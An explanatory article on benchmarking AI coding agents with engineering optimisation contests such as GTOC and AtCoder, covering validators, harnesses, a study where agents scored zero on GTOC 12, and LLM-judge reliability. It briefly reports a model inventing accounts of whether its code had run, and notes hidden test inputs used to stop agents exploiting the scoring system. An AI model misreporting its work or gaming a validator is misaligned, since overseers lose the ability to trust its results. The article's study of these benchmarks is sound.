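# Testing AI coding agents on engineering optimisation competitions

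## What is an engineering optimisation competition, and how does an AI agent enter one?

An engineering optimisation competition sets a hard design or planning problem and ranks entrants by the score a checking program gives their answers. The problems come from or resemble practical work, such as routing spacecraft, cutting glass with little waste, loading trucks and scheduling repairs on a power grid. The European Space Agency (ESA) started the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC) in 2005, and teams of aerospace engineers still compete in it. The ROADEF/EURO Challenge takes its problems from companies such as the glassmaker Saint-Gobain and the carmaker Renault. The Japanese company AtCoder runs a programming version, the AtCoder Heuristic Contest. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reports ten to eighteen of these contests a year, with about 1,000 participants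 in each.

GTOC began as a way to compare methods. Specialists had been presenting each new technique with the trajectories it handled well, and ESA described comparing the techniques as "difficult, if not impossible". GTOC made the comparison possible by giving everyone the same problem and rules. Researchers who test AI coding agents have borrowed such contests for much the same reason. They also get a scoring method that needs no human judge, and often a record of how well skilled people did on the same problem.

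### A delivery round

For example, a van leaves its depot at 9:00, visits three customers, A, B and C, and drives home. Each kilometre takes two minutes, and unloading takes no time. The depot is 6 km from A, 9 km from B and 5 km from C. A is 6 km from B and 9 km from C, and B is 7 km from C. B is a café that must have its bread by 9:20.

The length of the round is the *objective*, the number an entrant tries to make as small (in other problems, as large) as possible. The rules that an answer must keep are the *constraints*: visit every customer once, start and finish at the depot, reach the café in its time window. These particular distances and this deadline make up one *instance* of the problem, and tomorrow's addresses would make another. An answer that breaks no constraint is a *feasible solution*, however long the drive. The *validator* is the program that checks feasibility and computes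 the score. For this instance it has only six possible orders to deal with:

| Order of visits | Length | Arrival at B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24 km | 9:24 | rejected |
| C, B, A | 24 km | 9:24 | rejected |
| B, A, C | 29 km | 9:18 | feasible |
| C, A, B | 29 km | 9:40 | rejected |
| B, C, A | 31 km | 9:18 | feasible |
| A, C, B | 31 km | 9:44 | rejected |

The shortest round is 24 km, but it earns no score because the bread arrives four minutes late in either direction. The best answer is a 29 km round.

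*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks from Navers Lab, puts the same arrangement into symbols. For a candidate answer *x* the validator returns two values: a flag *v(x)*, which is 1 if *x* is feasible and 0 if not, and a score *s(x)*, which means something only when the flag is 1. An entrant's result is the highest *s(x)* among its feasible candidates. (Where shorter is better, the score can simply be the length with a minus sign, so 29 km beats 31 km as −29 beats −31.)

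The penalty for an invalid answer depends on the contest. In the ninth GTOC, in 2017, an invalid file had no effect on the team's score. In *Frontier-Eng*, an invalid answer uses up one of the agent's limited attempts. In one AtCoder contest, a single infeasible output among 100 test cases reduced the whole submission's score to zero, which gives entrants good reason to be cautious.

The validator is called an evaluator in *Frontier-Eng*, a scorer in *ALE-Bench*, and an output validator in Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for packaging contest problems.

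### Why no score counts as full marks

Most coding tests for AI are pass/fail. Each problem has an intended solution, and a judge runs the submitted program on test cases to check whether it is correct. The International Olympiad in Informatics works broadly like this, as do most of the benchmarks that AI developers quote. Once models get a perfect score, such a test can't measure further improvement.

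The perfect delivery round for three customers can also be found by hand, by checking all six possible sequences, but twenty customers can be visited in about 2.4 quintillion sequences. The AtCoder contest with the zero-score rule, ahc006, asked entrants to choose 50 of 1,000 food orders and plan a route that visits each restaurant before the matching customer. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of combinations at roughly 10^200, far too many to check them all.

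An entrant in ahc006 sees a point score instead of a percentage. A route of length *T* earns 100,000,000 / (1,000 + *T*) points, rounded, and the points are added up over 100 test cases. A route of length 9,000 earns 10,000 points, and one of length 8,000 earns 11,111. Only a route of length zero would earn the formula's maximum of 100,000, which is impossible because every restaurant lies at least 100 units from its customer. The highest achievable score is therefore lower, and nobody knows what it is.

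Imajuku and colleagues note that participants often beat a contest's winning score by continuing to work after the contest closes. Researchers therefore tend to measure against the best value anyone has reported, which can also be beaten. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four agents improve a program for scheduling jobs through a row of machines. Three of the resulting programs beat the recorded best at least once, the most successful in five of 1,800 runs. For some well-studied instances, however, mathematicians have proved the optimum, so an entrant can reach a perfect score.

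### Three kinds of entry

Contests differ in what the entrant hands over, and for an AI agent this changes the nature of the test.

Entrants in a trajectory competition compute a solution by any method they like and upload it as a file of numbers. The organisers publish all the data; for the 2025 edition, ESA's *GTOC 13* lists a problem statement, three data files and a description of the submission format. Izzo (2023), announcing the twelfth edition, promised that software would verify and score every file and post the result to a leaderboard. Smaller events work the same way. The 2026 ACP Summer School hackathon supplies a folder of instances and grades each uploaded solution file separately. The organisers never see the program that produced the file, so it can be slow, badly written and useful for only that instance.

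In heuristic programming and operations research contests, entrants submit a program. The organisers run it under a time limit on instances the entrant has not seen and score the output. An AtCoder entrant has between four hours and two weeks to write the program, which then typically gets between two and ten seconds for each test case. Lv and colleagues gave agents 15 practice instances of the Saint-Gobain glass-cutting problem and scored the finished programs on 15 others, with an hour for each. The language model takes no part in these scored runs, so whatever it worked out about cutting glass must already be in the code and must also work for other orders of glass.

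In server-tuning contests, entrants submit a running system. In Japan's ISUCON, for instance, teams speed up a slow web service, and the organisers then send it a heavy load of requests. The score is a measurement, such as the number of requests served, so it depends on the machine and varies a little from one test to the next. An entry is feasible if it still gives correct replies. The nearest research equivalent is ISO-Bench, which Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built from 54 past improvements to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models to users. An agent receives the full code and a description of the bottleneck, and has 120 minutes to produce a change. ISO-Bench then measures throughput and delay, and ignores gains below 5 per cent because measurements on graphics processors vary between runs.

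Some benchmarks fall between those that test a program and those that test a running system. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 tasks from scientific software and supercomputing competitions. The agent starts with a working program and must make it faster without changing what it computes.

### What "hidden validator" can mean

Descriptions of these tests often mention a hidden validator, and the phrase covers several different arrangements.

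Some competitions hide the validator's code. AtCoder contestants normally cannot read the official scorer, but AtCoder gives them a visualiser that reproduces much of what it does. *Frontier-Eng* hides less. For example, in its task on running a data centre, the agent can read how the simulator works but cannot alter it.

More often, the instances are hidden. During a contest, AtCoder tests each submission on 50 to 300 hidden cases, but contestants have the generator that produces such cases, so they know what kind of data to expect. Lv and colleagues withheld more in their machine-scheduling task, where the practice instances had 100 or 200 jobs and the final ones had 300 to 800. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses randomised hidden inputs, partly to stop agents from exploiting the testing system.

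The final scores can be hidden as well. In its long contests, AtCoder uses the small set of test cases for the public ranking, then uses a larger set to determine the final result after the contest closes. Some organisers freeze the leaderboard, so late submissions count but nobody can see how they affect the ranking.

The simplest submission systems give no usable feedback. The ninth GTOC gave detailed feedback on some errors and almost none on others. According to ESA's *Submission Rules*, a new file first went through 19 checks, and a failure produced an error code and a description. Teams could try out this stage by putting TRIAL in the file name. The server then compared the file with the team's earlier missions, for example to see whether two of them visited the same piece of debris. A file that failed this comparison turned red in the list with no reason given, so the team needed its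 own checker to find the fault.

An agent that has to write its own validator has a much harder task than one that can query the official program freely, even if both setups are reported as "hidden".

### Model, harness and agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program on its own. The *harness* is the software around the model that does these things. It holds the instructions, tools, memory and control loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the harness of its coding product Codex as "the core agent loop and execution logic". An *agent* is the model and the harness together, working without human help. Lv and colleagues insist on this distinction, and Liu and colleagues list each of their 16 agents as a model paired with a harness.

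The harness can matter as much as the model. In 2025 Imajuku and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in three harnesses on ten AtCoder problems, with four hours per problem. On AtCoder's performance scale, which runs from about 0 to 3,500, the model averaged 903 in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness; 1,198 in a plain loop of repeated refinement; and 1,879 in ALE-Agent, which the researchers had built for such contests. ALE-Agent cost about $100 per problem, compared with $11 for the plain loop and $3 for OpenHands, so the higher scores came partly from spending more.

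The *budget* is the limit on an attempt, and it can be set in money, hours, processor time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Many tests limit the number of *evaluation calls*, or uses of the validator during the work. *VeRO* (2026), a framework for testing agents that improve other agents, counts the calls and blocks any beyond the limit. The time needed for each call varies widely between tasks. ALE-Agent could test a candidate program on 50 inputs in about ten seconds. In the glass-cutting task, one full evaluation required 45 runs of up to 15 minutes each, or up to about 11 hours of solving, which the researchers shortened by doing 15 runs at a time.

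One complete attempt by one agent at one problem is a *run*. Anthropic calls it a trial and recommends several per task, because a model's output varies from one to the next. The variation can be large. When *Frontier-Eng* repeated its test of GPT-5.4 under the same protocol, the model's average rank among nine moved from 5.68 to 3.54, from the lower part of the table to the top. Executing a finished program ten times shows how consistent that program is, but not how different the agent's program might have been in another run.

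### The working loop

Suppose the delivery problem now has 200 customers, and the entry must be a program. The agent starts by reading the task materials. In Lv and colleagues' set-up, these include a task file with the objective, permitted actions and budget, as well as the problem documents, practice instances and validator. The harness passes this text to the model.

The model then writes out a plan, perhaps to build a round quickly by always driving to the nearest customer, and then to swap pairs of stops for as long as doing so shortens the round. It writes the code and asks the harness to save and run it. The harness does so and adds whatever the program prints to the text that the model receives next. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026), which connected the official GTOC 12 validator to an agent, reports a bug that kept the output from reaching later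 steps. Until this was fixed, the model made up accounts of whether its code had run.

Feedback ranges from a single number to a detailed report. In *ALE-Bench*, a test run returns the verdict (a compilation error, a time-out, a wrong format, or acceptance with a score) and the program's output, running time and memory use. For the delivery program, a useful message might be that customer 57 received its goods four minutes late. Early messages are often about problems unrelated to optimisation. In the GTOC 12 tests, stray line endings in the solution file frequently crashed the validator. The researchers added a warning about them to the agent's instructions and told it to fix one error at a time.

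Then the agent revises its attempt, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the agent completes its plan. Harnesses differ in how the next step is chosen. In Codex and similar products, the model chooses each action, such as running another test, inspecting the data or starting over. In a fixed workflow such as OpenEvolve, an outer program stores earlier attempts, shows some of them to the model, and asks for a new version. The agent that del Campo and colleagues adapted arranges its attempts as a tree, so it can return to an older version when a newer one fails to produce an improvement.

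The last step is submission. GTOC teams can upload files for weeks and watch the leaderboard, but *ALE-Bench* allows only one final evaluation, which ends the session. The agent has to pick a single version, usually the one that scored best on the cases it could see, and part of that score may be specific to those cases. It also has to decide when to stop. In 2025, Imajuku and colleagues suspected from OpenHands' low bills that it often stopped with much of its four hours unused.

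## What does a trajectory optimisation competition demand?

GTOC teams have about four weeks to design a complete spacecraft mission, including every encounter and engine burn. Dario Izzo of ESA proposed the contest. Seventeen groups entered the first edition, in 2005, which asked them to hit an asteroid with a spacecraft and change its orbit as much as possible. According to ESA's *Origins*, the organisers hoped that each winner would set and referee the next problem, and this became the custom. Tsinghua University in Beijing won the 11th edition and set the 12th. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) won the 12th and set the 13th, which Tsinghua won.

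Experience evidently helps, as the same teams keep doing well. JPL has five of the thirteen wins in ESA's *The complete list of each edition winner and the full rankings*, and ESA points out that the top three of 2025 were also the top three of 2021, in the same order. Ready-made software may matter less than expected. Armellin, Bellome and colleagues (2024) report in *GTOC 12* that their team, TheAntipodes, came fifth in 2023 with programs it had written almost entirely during the contest.

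### GTOC 12: a fleet of mining ships

In the 2023 edition, teams planned a fleet of ships to mine asteroids between 1 January 2035 and 1 January 2050, with 60,000 asteroids to choose from. A ship sets down a 40 kg mining device, and the same ship or another one returns at least a year later for the material. A miner produces 10 kg a year, so an asteroid visited in 2037 and again in 2047 yields 100 kg. The material counts only once a ship has carried it back to Earth. The objective is

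J = B₁M₁ + B₂M₂ + … + B₆₀₀₀₀M₆₀₀₀₀

where *M* is the mass brought home from an asteroid, in kilograms, and *B* is a bonus coefficient that starts at 1. Most of the terms are zero, because even the winner mined only 313 asteroids.

Each ship weighs at most 3,000 kg at launch. The empty ship accounts for 500 kg of this and the miners (no more than 20) for 40 kg each, which leaves the rest for propellant. The electric engine pushes with at most 0.6 newtons, about the weight of an egg. Two equations describe what this does to the ship's velocity **v** and mass *m*:

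d**v**/dt = −μ**r**/r³ + (T/m)**α**

dm/dt = −T/(I g₀)

The first term is the Sun's gravity, with **r** the ship's position relative to the Sun and μ a constant for the Sun's pull. The second comes from the engine, with thrust *T* in the direction **α**. In the lower equation, *I* is the specific impulse (here 4,000 seconds), which measures how efficiently the engine uses propellant, and g₀ is gravity at the Earth's surface. In a day at full thrust, a fully loaded ship changes its speed by about 17 metres per second and burns 1.3 kg of propellant. A change of 1 km/s therefore takes nearly two months, so the engine has to run for much of the journey.

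The ship must leave from the Earth's position, at no more than 6 km/s relative to the Earth. At an asteroid, it must match the asteroid's position and velocity. This is called a rendezvous, and it takes far more propellant than flying past. To unload, the ship only needs to pass the Earth at 6 km/s or less. It may never come closer to the Sun than 0.3 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

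### Why one poor ship can sink a fleet

The organisers tied the number of ships to how well the ships perform. If *M̄* is the average mass that a ship brings home, the number of ships *N* must satisfy

N ≤ min(100, 2 exp(0.004 M̄))

| Average per ship | Ships allowed | Total brought home |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kg | 9 | 3,600 kg |
| 600 kg | 22 | 13,200 kg |
| 720 kg | 35 | 25,200 kg |
| 800 kg | 49 | 39,200 kg |

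Halving the yield per ship from 800 kg to 400 kg cuts the total by a factor of almost eleven. A team that adds ships until it runs out of time will do badly, because each weak ship lowers the average yield, which lowers the limit on fleet size. JPL's winning fleet had 35 ships and averaged 719.8 kg. If one ship had carried only 400 kg, the average would have dropped to 710.7 kg and the limit to 34 ships, making the 35-ship fleet infeasible.

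The rule also makes small gains valuable. A 36th ship required an average of 722.6 kg, less than 3 kg above JPL's average. According to ESA's *GTOC 12*, JPL was working on a 36-ship fleet when the contest ended, and finished it a few months later with an average of 724.0 kg.

The bonus coefficient made teams' scores depend on one another. For each asteroid,

B = [1 + 2(1 + 0.05 × S)^−0.1] / 3

where *S* is the total mass that all teams on the leaderboard had mined from it. Once the teams had taken 100 kg between them, the coefficient was down to 0.89, and at 500 kg it was 0.81. Teams thus had a reason to look for good asteroids that nobody else had found, and a score could fall while its owner did nothing. JPL brought home 25,192.7 kg and scored 22,532.672, about 89 per cent of the raw mass. Its later 36-ship fleet carried 26,062.6 kg but would have scored only 21,904.51 with the coefficients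 as they stood at the end. When del Campo and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents, they fixed every *B* at 1, so a score in their version is simply the mass in kilograms.

JPL won by a wide margin over the runner-up, which scored 17,727.638. Ten of the 28 teams on ESA's final leaderboard scored below 1,000. A team that sent only one ship to one asteroid earned 115.784 points.

### How a human team finds a route

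Nobody can compute an accurate trajectory for every possible sequence of asteroids. Teams therefore use rough, fast calculations to discard most of the sequences, and compute accurate trajectories only for the rest. Petropoulos (2017) describes this approach in JPL's winning entry for GTOC 9, which was about clearing space debris, and Armellin and colleagues describe it in detail for GTOC 12.

TheAntipodes first calculated the scores of fleets of identical ships, varying the time and fuel needed for a hop between asteroids. The best fleets in these calculations had 20 to 40 ships, each mining around ten asteroids. The team then decided that every ship would collect only from miners it had placed itself, and that they would ignore the bonus until the end. This let them plan each ship separately. Yam (2024), in *Asteroid Mining*, notes that ESA's fourth-placed team also ruled out cooperation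 between ships, and that this was suboptimal. After the contest, TheAntipodes combined parts of JPL's solution with new ships of their own. Their best fleet with some cooperation brought home 28,975 kg, against 27,045 kg for their best fleet without it. Ruling out cooperation may therefore have reduced the mass returned by around 7 per cent, though neither fleet is known to be optimal.

TheAntipodes next shortened the list of targets by discarding asteroids with very large, elongated or tilted orbits, about a fifth of the 60,000. For the rest, the team needed to estimate how much a ship would have to change its velocity to fly from any one to any other on any date. It did this by solving Lambert's problem, which is to find the orbit on which a ship would coast between two given positions in a given flight time. The ship has to change its velocity to get onto that orbit and again to match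 its target, and the sum of those changes is written Δv. A computer solves one such problem in about a microsecond. The team calculated Δv at five-day intervals across the mission and grouped together asteroids that stayed easy to reach from one another throughout, with an average Δv of 3 km/s or less.

Within a group, the team built each ship's route one asteroid at a time using *beam search*. Suppose the group holds 50 asteroids and a hop can last from 170 to 250 days in steps of five, giving 17 possible durations. There are then more than 10^27 possible routes through ten of the asteroids. Beam search avoids checking them all by ranking the unfinished routes after every hop and keeping only the best few. With a beam width of 20, the program extends each of the 20 surviving routes in every possible way, which produces about 16,000 candidates, and keeps the 20 with the lowest total Δv. It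 may therefore discard a route whose early hops need a lot of Δv but whose final total would have been low.

TheAntipodes mostly used a width of 20. They also got better results with an unusual search order, planning the outward half of the mission forwards from launch and the collecting half backwards from the return to Earth. Saving time near either end helps more than saving it in the middle, because the ship can place more miners earlier or collect from more of them later.

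### From a rough route to an accurate one

The quick estimates were too optimistic. A Lambert orbit assumes that the ship changes velocity in an instant, while the real engine needs weeks. In one group of 56 asteroids, the plain beam search found a nine-asteroid route that was 391 kg short of propellant in the accurate calculation. By trial and error, the team found a rule that excluded hops with too little time for the velocity change they required, and the shortfall for a nine-asteroid route dropped to 163 kg. Armellin and colleagues count this rule among the key advances of the last few days. When they properly refined routes found with and without the rule after the contest, however, both kinds did about equally well, so the rule's main benefit was to save repair work when the team had little time for it.

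The team used sequential convex programming for the accurate calculation. The equations of motion are nonlinear, which makes them hard to optimise directly, but a linear approximation describes the motion well close to a trial path. This approximation makes the problem convex, meaning that any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best one overall, and standard solvers handle such problems quickly. The program solves the approximate problem, uses the answer as its new trial path, and repeats until the approximation and the true motion agree. With thrust settings that changed every five days, calculating a complete nine-asteroid mission took about half a second on a desktop processor.

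This gave the best use of the engine for a fixed list of dates, but the dates came from the beam search and were often poor. The team looked at plots of the thrust, changed the date of a rendezvous by hand, and ran the optimiser again. In one example this raised a ship's yield from 649.99 kg to 711.29 kg. Under the fleet rule, a fleet averaging the lower yield could have 26 ships and bring home about 16,900 kg, while one averaging the higher yield could have 34 and bring home about 24,200 kg.

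The teams chose their fleets last. Each asteroid can be mined only once, and many of the stored routes used the same asteroids. TheAntipodes used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters good selections, and took the bonus into account at this stage. ESA's team wrote the choice as an integer linear programme, with a yes-or-no variable for each stored route. TheAntipodes' final fleet of 27 ships scored 15,488.896, and ESA's 28 ships scored 15,727.902.

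### What the validator checks

Teams submit a text file with a section for each ship. Each line starts with the ship's number, a code for the event and the date. For a launch, rendezvous or flyby, two lines record the position, velocity and mass immediately before and after the event. For an engine burn, the file must list the thrust at one-day intervals. The file contains no lines for coasting, since gravity alone determines the path.

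The validator recomputes each ship's trajectory from one event to the next. It starts from the state recorded in the file at the first event, integrates the equations of motion using a smooth curve fitted through the daily thrust values, and compares the result with the state recorded at the next event. The position must agree to within 1,000 km, the velocity to within 1 metre per second and the mass to within a gram. An uncorrected error of 1 metre per second puts a ship roughly 8,600 km off course after 100 days, so a velocity error within the tolerance at one event can still cause a failure at the next. The dates, masses, speeds at Earth and number of ships must also satisfy the rules.

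Specialists can fail this check with a route that is mostly sound. TheAntipodes had a fast version of their optimiser that held the ship's acceleration constant within each time step. As the ship burned propellant and became lighter, the thrust had to fall slightly during the step, and the resulting files had trouble passing. The team kept the fast version but fed its answer into a second optimisation that held the thrust constant.

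GTOC 12's organisers supplied the validator's code and an example solution with the problem, so teams could test their own files. The check had become much stricter since the first edition in 2005. ESA's *Mission Analysis* reports that some entries went unranked that year because they missed the asteroid by more than 0.01 AU (1.5 million km) or because their files did not follow the example.

### GTOC 13: two hundred years under sail

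JPL released the 13th problem on 20 October 2025. *The sky's the limit* (Ballard, 2026) reports that 101 teams took part. In the problem, a single spacecraft travels to the fictional star Altaira, where it has 200 years to fly past as many of 310 bodies as it usefully can: ten planets, a dwarf planet called Yandi, 257 asteroids and 42 comets.

The craft carries no propellant. It has a 15,000-square-metre sail that reflects starlight, which can push the craft but never pull it towards the star. At 1 AU the sail can accelerate the 500 kg craft somewhat faster than GTOC 12's engine could accelerate a fully loaded mining ship, but the push weakens with the square of the distance from the star, so at 10 AU it is a hundred times weaker. Most of the steering therefore has to come from gravity assists, in which a planet bends the craft's path without changing its speed relative to the planet. The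 asteroids, comets and Yandi have no gravity in this problem, so visiting one earns points but doesn't help the craft reach the next target.

Yarndley, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Exoplanetary Tour Design with Solar Sails*, give the scoring formula, which in simplified notation is

J = b × c × (sum of w × S × F over the scoring flybys)

The weight *w* is 1 for an asteroid, 3 for a comet, and between 0.1 and 50 for a planet, with the outermost planet worth the most. *F* reduces the points for a fast flyby to as little as 20 per cent, so a comet passed at 50 km/s earns about 0.66 points instead of 3. *S* reduces the points for seeing a body again from a similar direction. At most 13 flybys of any one body can score. The factor *b* adds 20 per cent for visiting all the planets, Yandi and at least 13 asteroids or comets, and *c* adds between 2.5 and 13 per cent, depending on how early the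 team submits.

TheAntipodes, who came third, began by leaving out the sail. They ran beam searches over sequences of planets, keeping between 50,000 and 2.5 million unfinished tours at each step. These tours scored 200 to 220 points before bonuses, mostly from the outer planets. The team also learned from them a productive way to use the last century of the mission, and then had to fill the years before it.

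For this the team used Vulcan, a giant planet that orbits close to the star about every ten days. Visiting Vulcan earns almost no points, but its gravity is strong enough to turn a fast-moving craft sharply. After the flyby, the craft's orbit crosses Vulcan's again, and if the two orbital periods form a suitable ratio, the craft and planet return to the crossing point together. For example, the craft can make two laps while Vulcan makes 45, so they meet again after about 450 days. The team looked for such orbits that also passed a comet along the way, and chained them together with another beam search. The craft passed the comets too fast to earn full points, but the flybys came in quick succession. This phase lasted about 75 years and earned about 1.35 points a year before bonuses.

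The beam search deliberately accepted routes in which the craft's arrival and departure speeds at Vulcan differed by up to about 20 km/s. In a real gravity assist the two speeds are equal, so the team relied on sequential convex programming to remove the difference using the sail. This was sometimes impossible, so they ran the accurate optimiser after every few hops. If it failed, they identified the hop responsible, blocked it, and restarted the search from an earlier point. Yarndley and colleagues describe this supervision as the main bottleneck in their method. Computing power was less of a problem, since refining a 19-leg stretch of the tour took under ten seconds on one thread of a desktop processor.

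The submitted trajectory made 252 flybys, of which 133 counted: 57 of planets, two of Yandi and 74 of comets. Their weights totalled 543.3 points. The speed penalty removed 265.1 points, and the penalty for repeated views removed 3.8. Bonuses brought the final score to 337.878.

Looking back, Yarndley and colleagues say that the sail helped mainly by slightly shifting the date of the encounter with Vulcan, rather than by reshaping the craft's approach directly, as they had assumed. Vulcan moves so quickly that a small shift in date changed the geometry of the encounter. They think that a search built around this effect could have raised their score to about 360 to 370, and that the winning team, Tsinghua's THU-LAD, had handled this phase better. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team wins 13th Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition* describes the highest-scoring trajectory, which passed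 some 150 bodies, but does not give its score.

Competitors could enter with far less. *Trajectory Optimization with a Solar Sail* (2025) describes how a first-time entrant, working alone on two laptops, reached the leaderboard. The entrant chose a sequence of seven planets, largely by physical intuition and trial and error, and used a standard optimisation routine to set the dates and sail angles. The weights of those seven planets total 129.1 points before any penalties, a little under a quarter of the third-placed team's 543.3.

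## How well do agents design trajectories?

In a study published in February 2026, del Campo and colleagues gave agents the GTOC 12 problem, and none scored any points. Even the human team that sent one ship to one asteroid had scored 115.784. The study used models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer agents have done far better on other spaceflight problems, but none of those problems requires everything that GTOC does.

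### A data-science agent in mission control

The researchers built their test from two existing parts. One is MLE-bench, a 2024 OpenAI benchmark that turns 75 past contests from the data-science website Kaggle into tasks for agents. An agent receives a contest's description and data, trains a predictive model and submits a file of predictions. MLE-bench awards bronze, silver or gold medals by comparing the result with the original human leaderboard.

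Del Campo and colleagues adapted this framework to GTOC 12. They converted the problem statement to plain text, removed all mention of training data and installed astrodynamics software. They also connected the official validator, so the agent could submit a trajectory file and read the errors. The agent had no internet access. Each attempt was limited to 50 steps or ten hours, including the time its programs spent running, while human teams had about four weeks.

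The other part is AIDE, a harness that searches through a tree of programs. AIDE begins with complete drafts. At each later step it picks an existing program, asks the model to repair or improve it, runs the result and adds it to the tree as a new branch. It normally continues from the best program so far. If one draft returns 200 kg and another 300 kg, AIDE develops the second. If the next version returns only 250 kg, AIDE can go back to the 300 kg draft and try a different change. On GTOC 12 every program scored zero, so AIDE could not use the scores to distinguish a nearly valid file from a hopeless one.

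AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview had the best results of any harness on MLE-bench, but others have since overtaken it. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six research agents on 18 tasks, places AIDE in the middle group and finds that a simple greedy strategy does about as well as the most complex tree search.

### Repairs that added new faults

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 drafts for the repair experiments. The researchers allowed up to five repairs for each of the first 50. Most of these programs failed for superficial reasons, such as bad indentation or calls to library functions that do not exist. The researchers then chose the 20 best drafts, allowed up to 20 repairs for each, and went through more than 600 iterations by hand.

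Mixed units caused the most trouble. The problem statement gives distances in kilometres, but some astrodynamics libraries default to other units, and the model often combined the two without converting. For example, if a program passes the Earth's distance from the Sun as 1 (astronomical unit) to a Lambert solver that expects kilometres, the solver looks for an orbit that starts one kilometre from the Sun's centre and finds nothing. The model tended to attribute such failures to trying too few launch dates, so it widened the search and failed again. It rarely printed the program's intermediate values, which would have exposed the mistake.

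Many repairs also changed several unrelated things, so fixing one fault introduced others. The model often kept adding the stray line ending that crashed the validator, even after repeated error messages. Some of its search methods were far too slow. Even at a microsecond per transfer, trying every ordered pair of the 60,000 asteroids takes an hour for each choice of departure and arrival dates.

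The instructions may have made the task harder by calling for a "full, non-naive initial solution generation pipeline" in a single Python script. A cautious human entrant would probably start with a file containing one ship and one asteroid, get it accepted and build from there.

Del Campo and colleagues describe repair experiments only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude wrote the best plans by their measure. The score of zero is therefore good evidence about one model from early 2025 in one harness, but much weaker evidence about the other models.

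### Marking the plans like exam papers

There were no valid trajectories to compare, so the researchers graded the written plans. Experts from the University of Auckland who had competed in GTOC 12 drew up 26 yes-or-no criteria. Four concern the objective, for example whether the plan places miners as early as possible. Five cover choosing asteroids, four cover calculating transfers, eight cover structuring the mission and five cover coordinating the fleet. Each of the nine models wrote 100 plans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked them all.

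| Model | Mean grade out of 26 | Objective | Transfers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.15 | 84% | 100% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.19 | 84% | 83% | 34% |
| o3 | 15.33 | 49% | 90% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 13.54 | 29% | 87% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.49 | 44% | 91% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.10 | 34% | 69% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.30 | 13% | 88% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 8.45 | 7% | 92% | 35% |
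| o1 | 5.46 | 7% | 57% | 14% |

The study's abstract gives the top score as 17.2, which matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, but the body reports 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores "nearly doubled" from 9.3 according to both, although 21.15 is about 2.3 times that figure.

Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor. The lowest score went to o1, partly because it often wrote its plan as disconnected, numbered comments in the code, and the judge gave these zero.

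The high marks for transfers should be discounted somewhat. According to the instructions printed with the study, the models were instructed to propose a fast method and a more accurate one for every part of the problem, with Lambert's problem given as an example of a fast one. Two of the four transfer criteria were recognising that accurate calculations are too slow at first and proposing fast approximations. Another was including a way to write the trajectory in the contest's file format. Every Claude Sonnet 4.5 plan earned that point, yet no agent in the study produced a file that the validator accepted, so a plan can earn full marks for mentioning a step that the program then gets wrong.

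### Would another judge agree?

To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 of GPT-5's plans five times each. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if repeated grades of a plan always match and close to 0 if the grades are mostly noise. The correlation for a single grade was 0.748, so about three quarters of the variation in grades came from real differences between plans and the rest from the judge's inconsistency.

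Averaging several readings cancels some of this noise. If one reading has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* readings has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.748 and *k* = 5, this gives 0.937, the figure that del Campo and colleagues report for the mean of five readings. The main experiment used only one reading per plan, but this matters less because each model's result is an average over 100 plans. However, repeated readings by the same judge can't reveal a bias that affects all of them.

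For this the researchers had four models mark ten plans from each of the four, including their own:

| Plans written by | Judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judged by Gemini 3 Pro | Judged by o3 | Judged by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.00 | 19.00 | 15.50 | 14.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.67 | 14.83 | 12.67 | 10.83 |
| o3 | 19.63 | 20.69 | 13.88 | 13.19 |
| GPT-5 | 15.88 | 19.75 | 13.06 | 10.75 |

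The two Gemini judges rank o3 above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the o3 and GPT-5 judges rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above o3. One judge ranks GPT-5's plans second of the four, and another ranks them last. Their grade ranges from 10.75 to 19.75 depending on the judge, and this nine-point range is about three quarters of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment. Every judge places Gemini 3 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the order at the top changes with the judge, so Del Campo and colleagues' conclusion that relative performance stays stable across judges holds only in part.

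Gemini 2.5 Pro was chosen as the main judge because it graded its own plans only 0.17 points below the average grade from the other three judges. GPT-5 graded its own plans 5.48 points below the others' average. But this comparison doesn't separate self-preference from strictness. GPT-5 graded every model's plans strictly, so its grades for its own plans were also low. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about average in strictness, which by itself would bring its difference close to zero.

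The researchers also planned to compare the judge's grades with those of human experts, but could not get the expert grades in time. The criteria also don't cover every sensible approach equally. For example, a plan earns a point for having one ship both place and collect its miners, a simplification that may have lost TheAntipodes around 7 per cent of their mass. The largest differences in the table probably reflect better plans, but a difference of two or three points could easily come from the choice of judge.

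### No accepted entry so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published result in which an autonomous agent produced a solution that passed the official validator for any problem from GTOC or the Space Optimisation Competition (SpOC). SpOC is a smaller event that ESA runs with GECCO, an academic conference on evolutionary computation.

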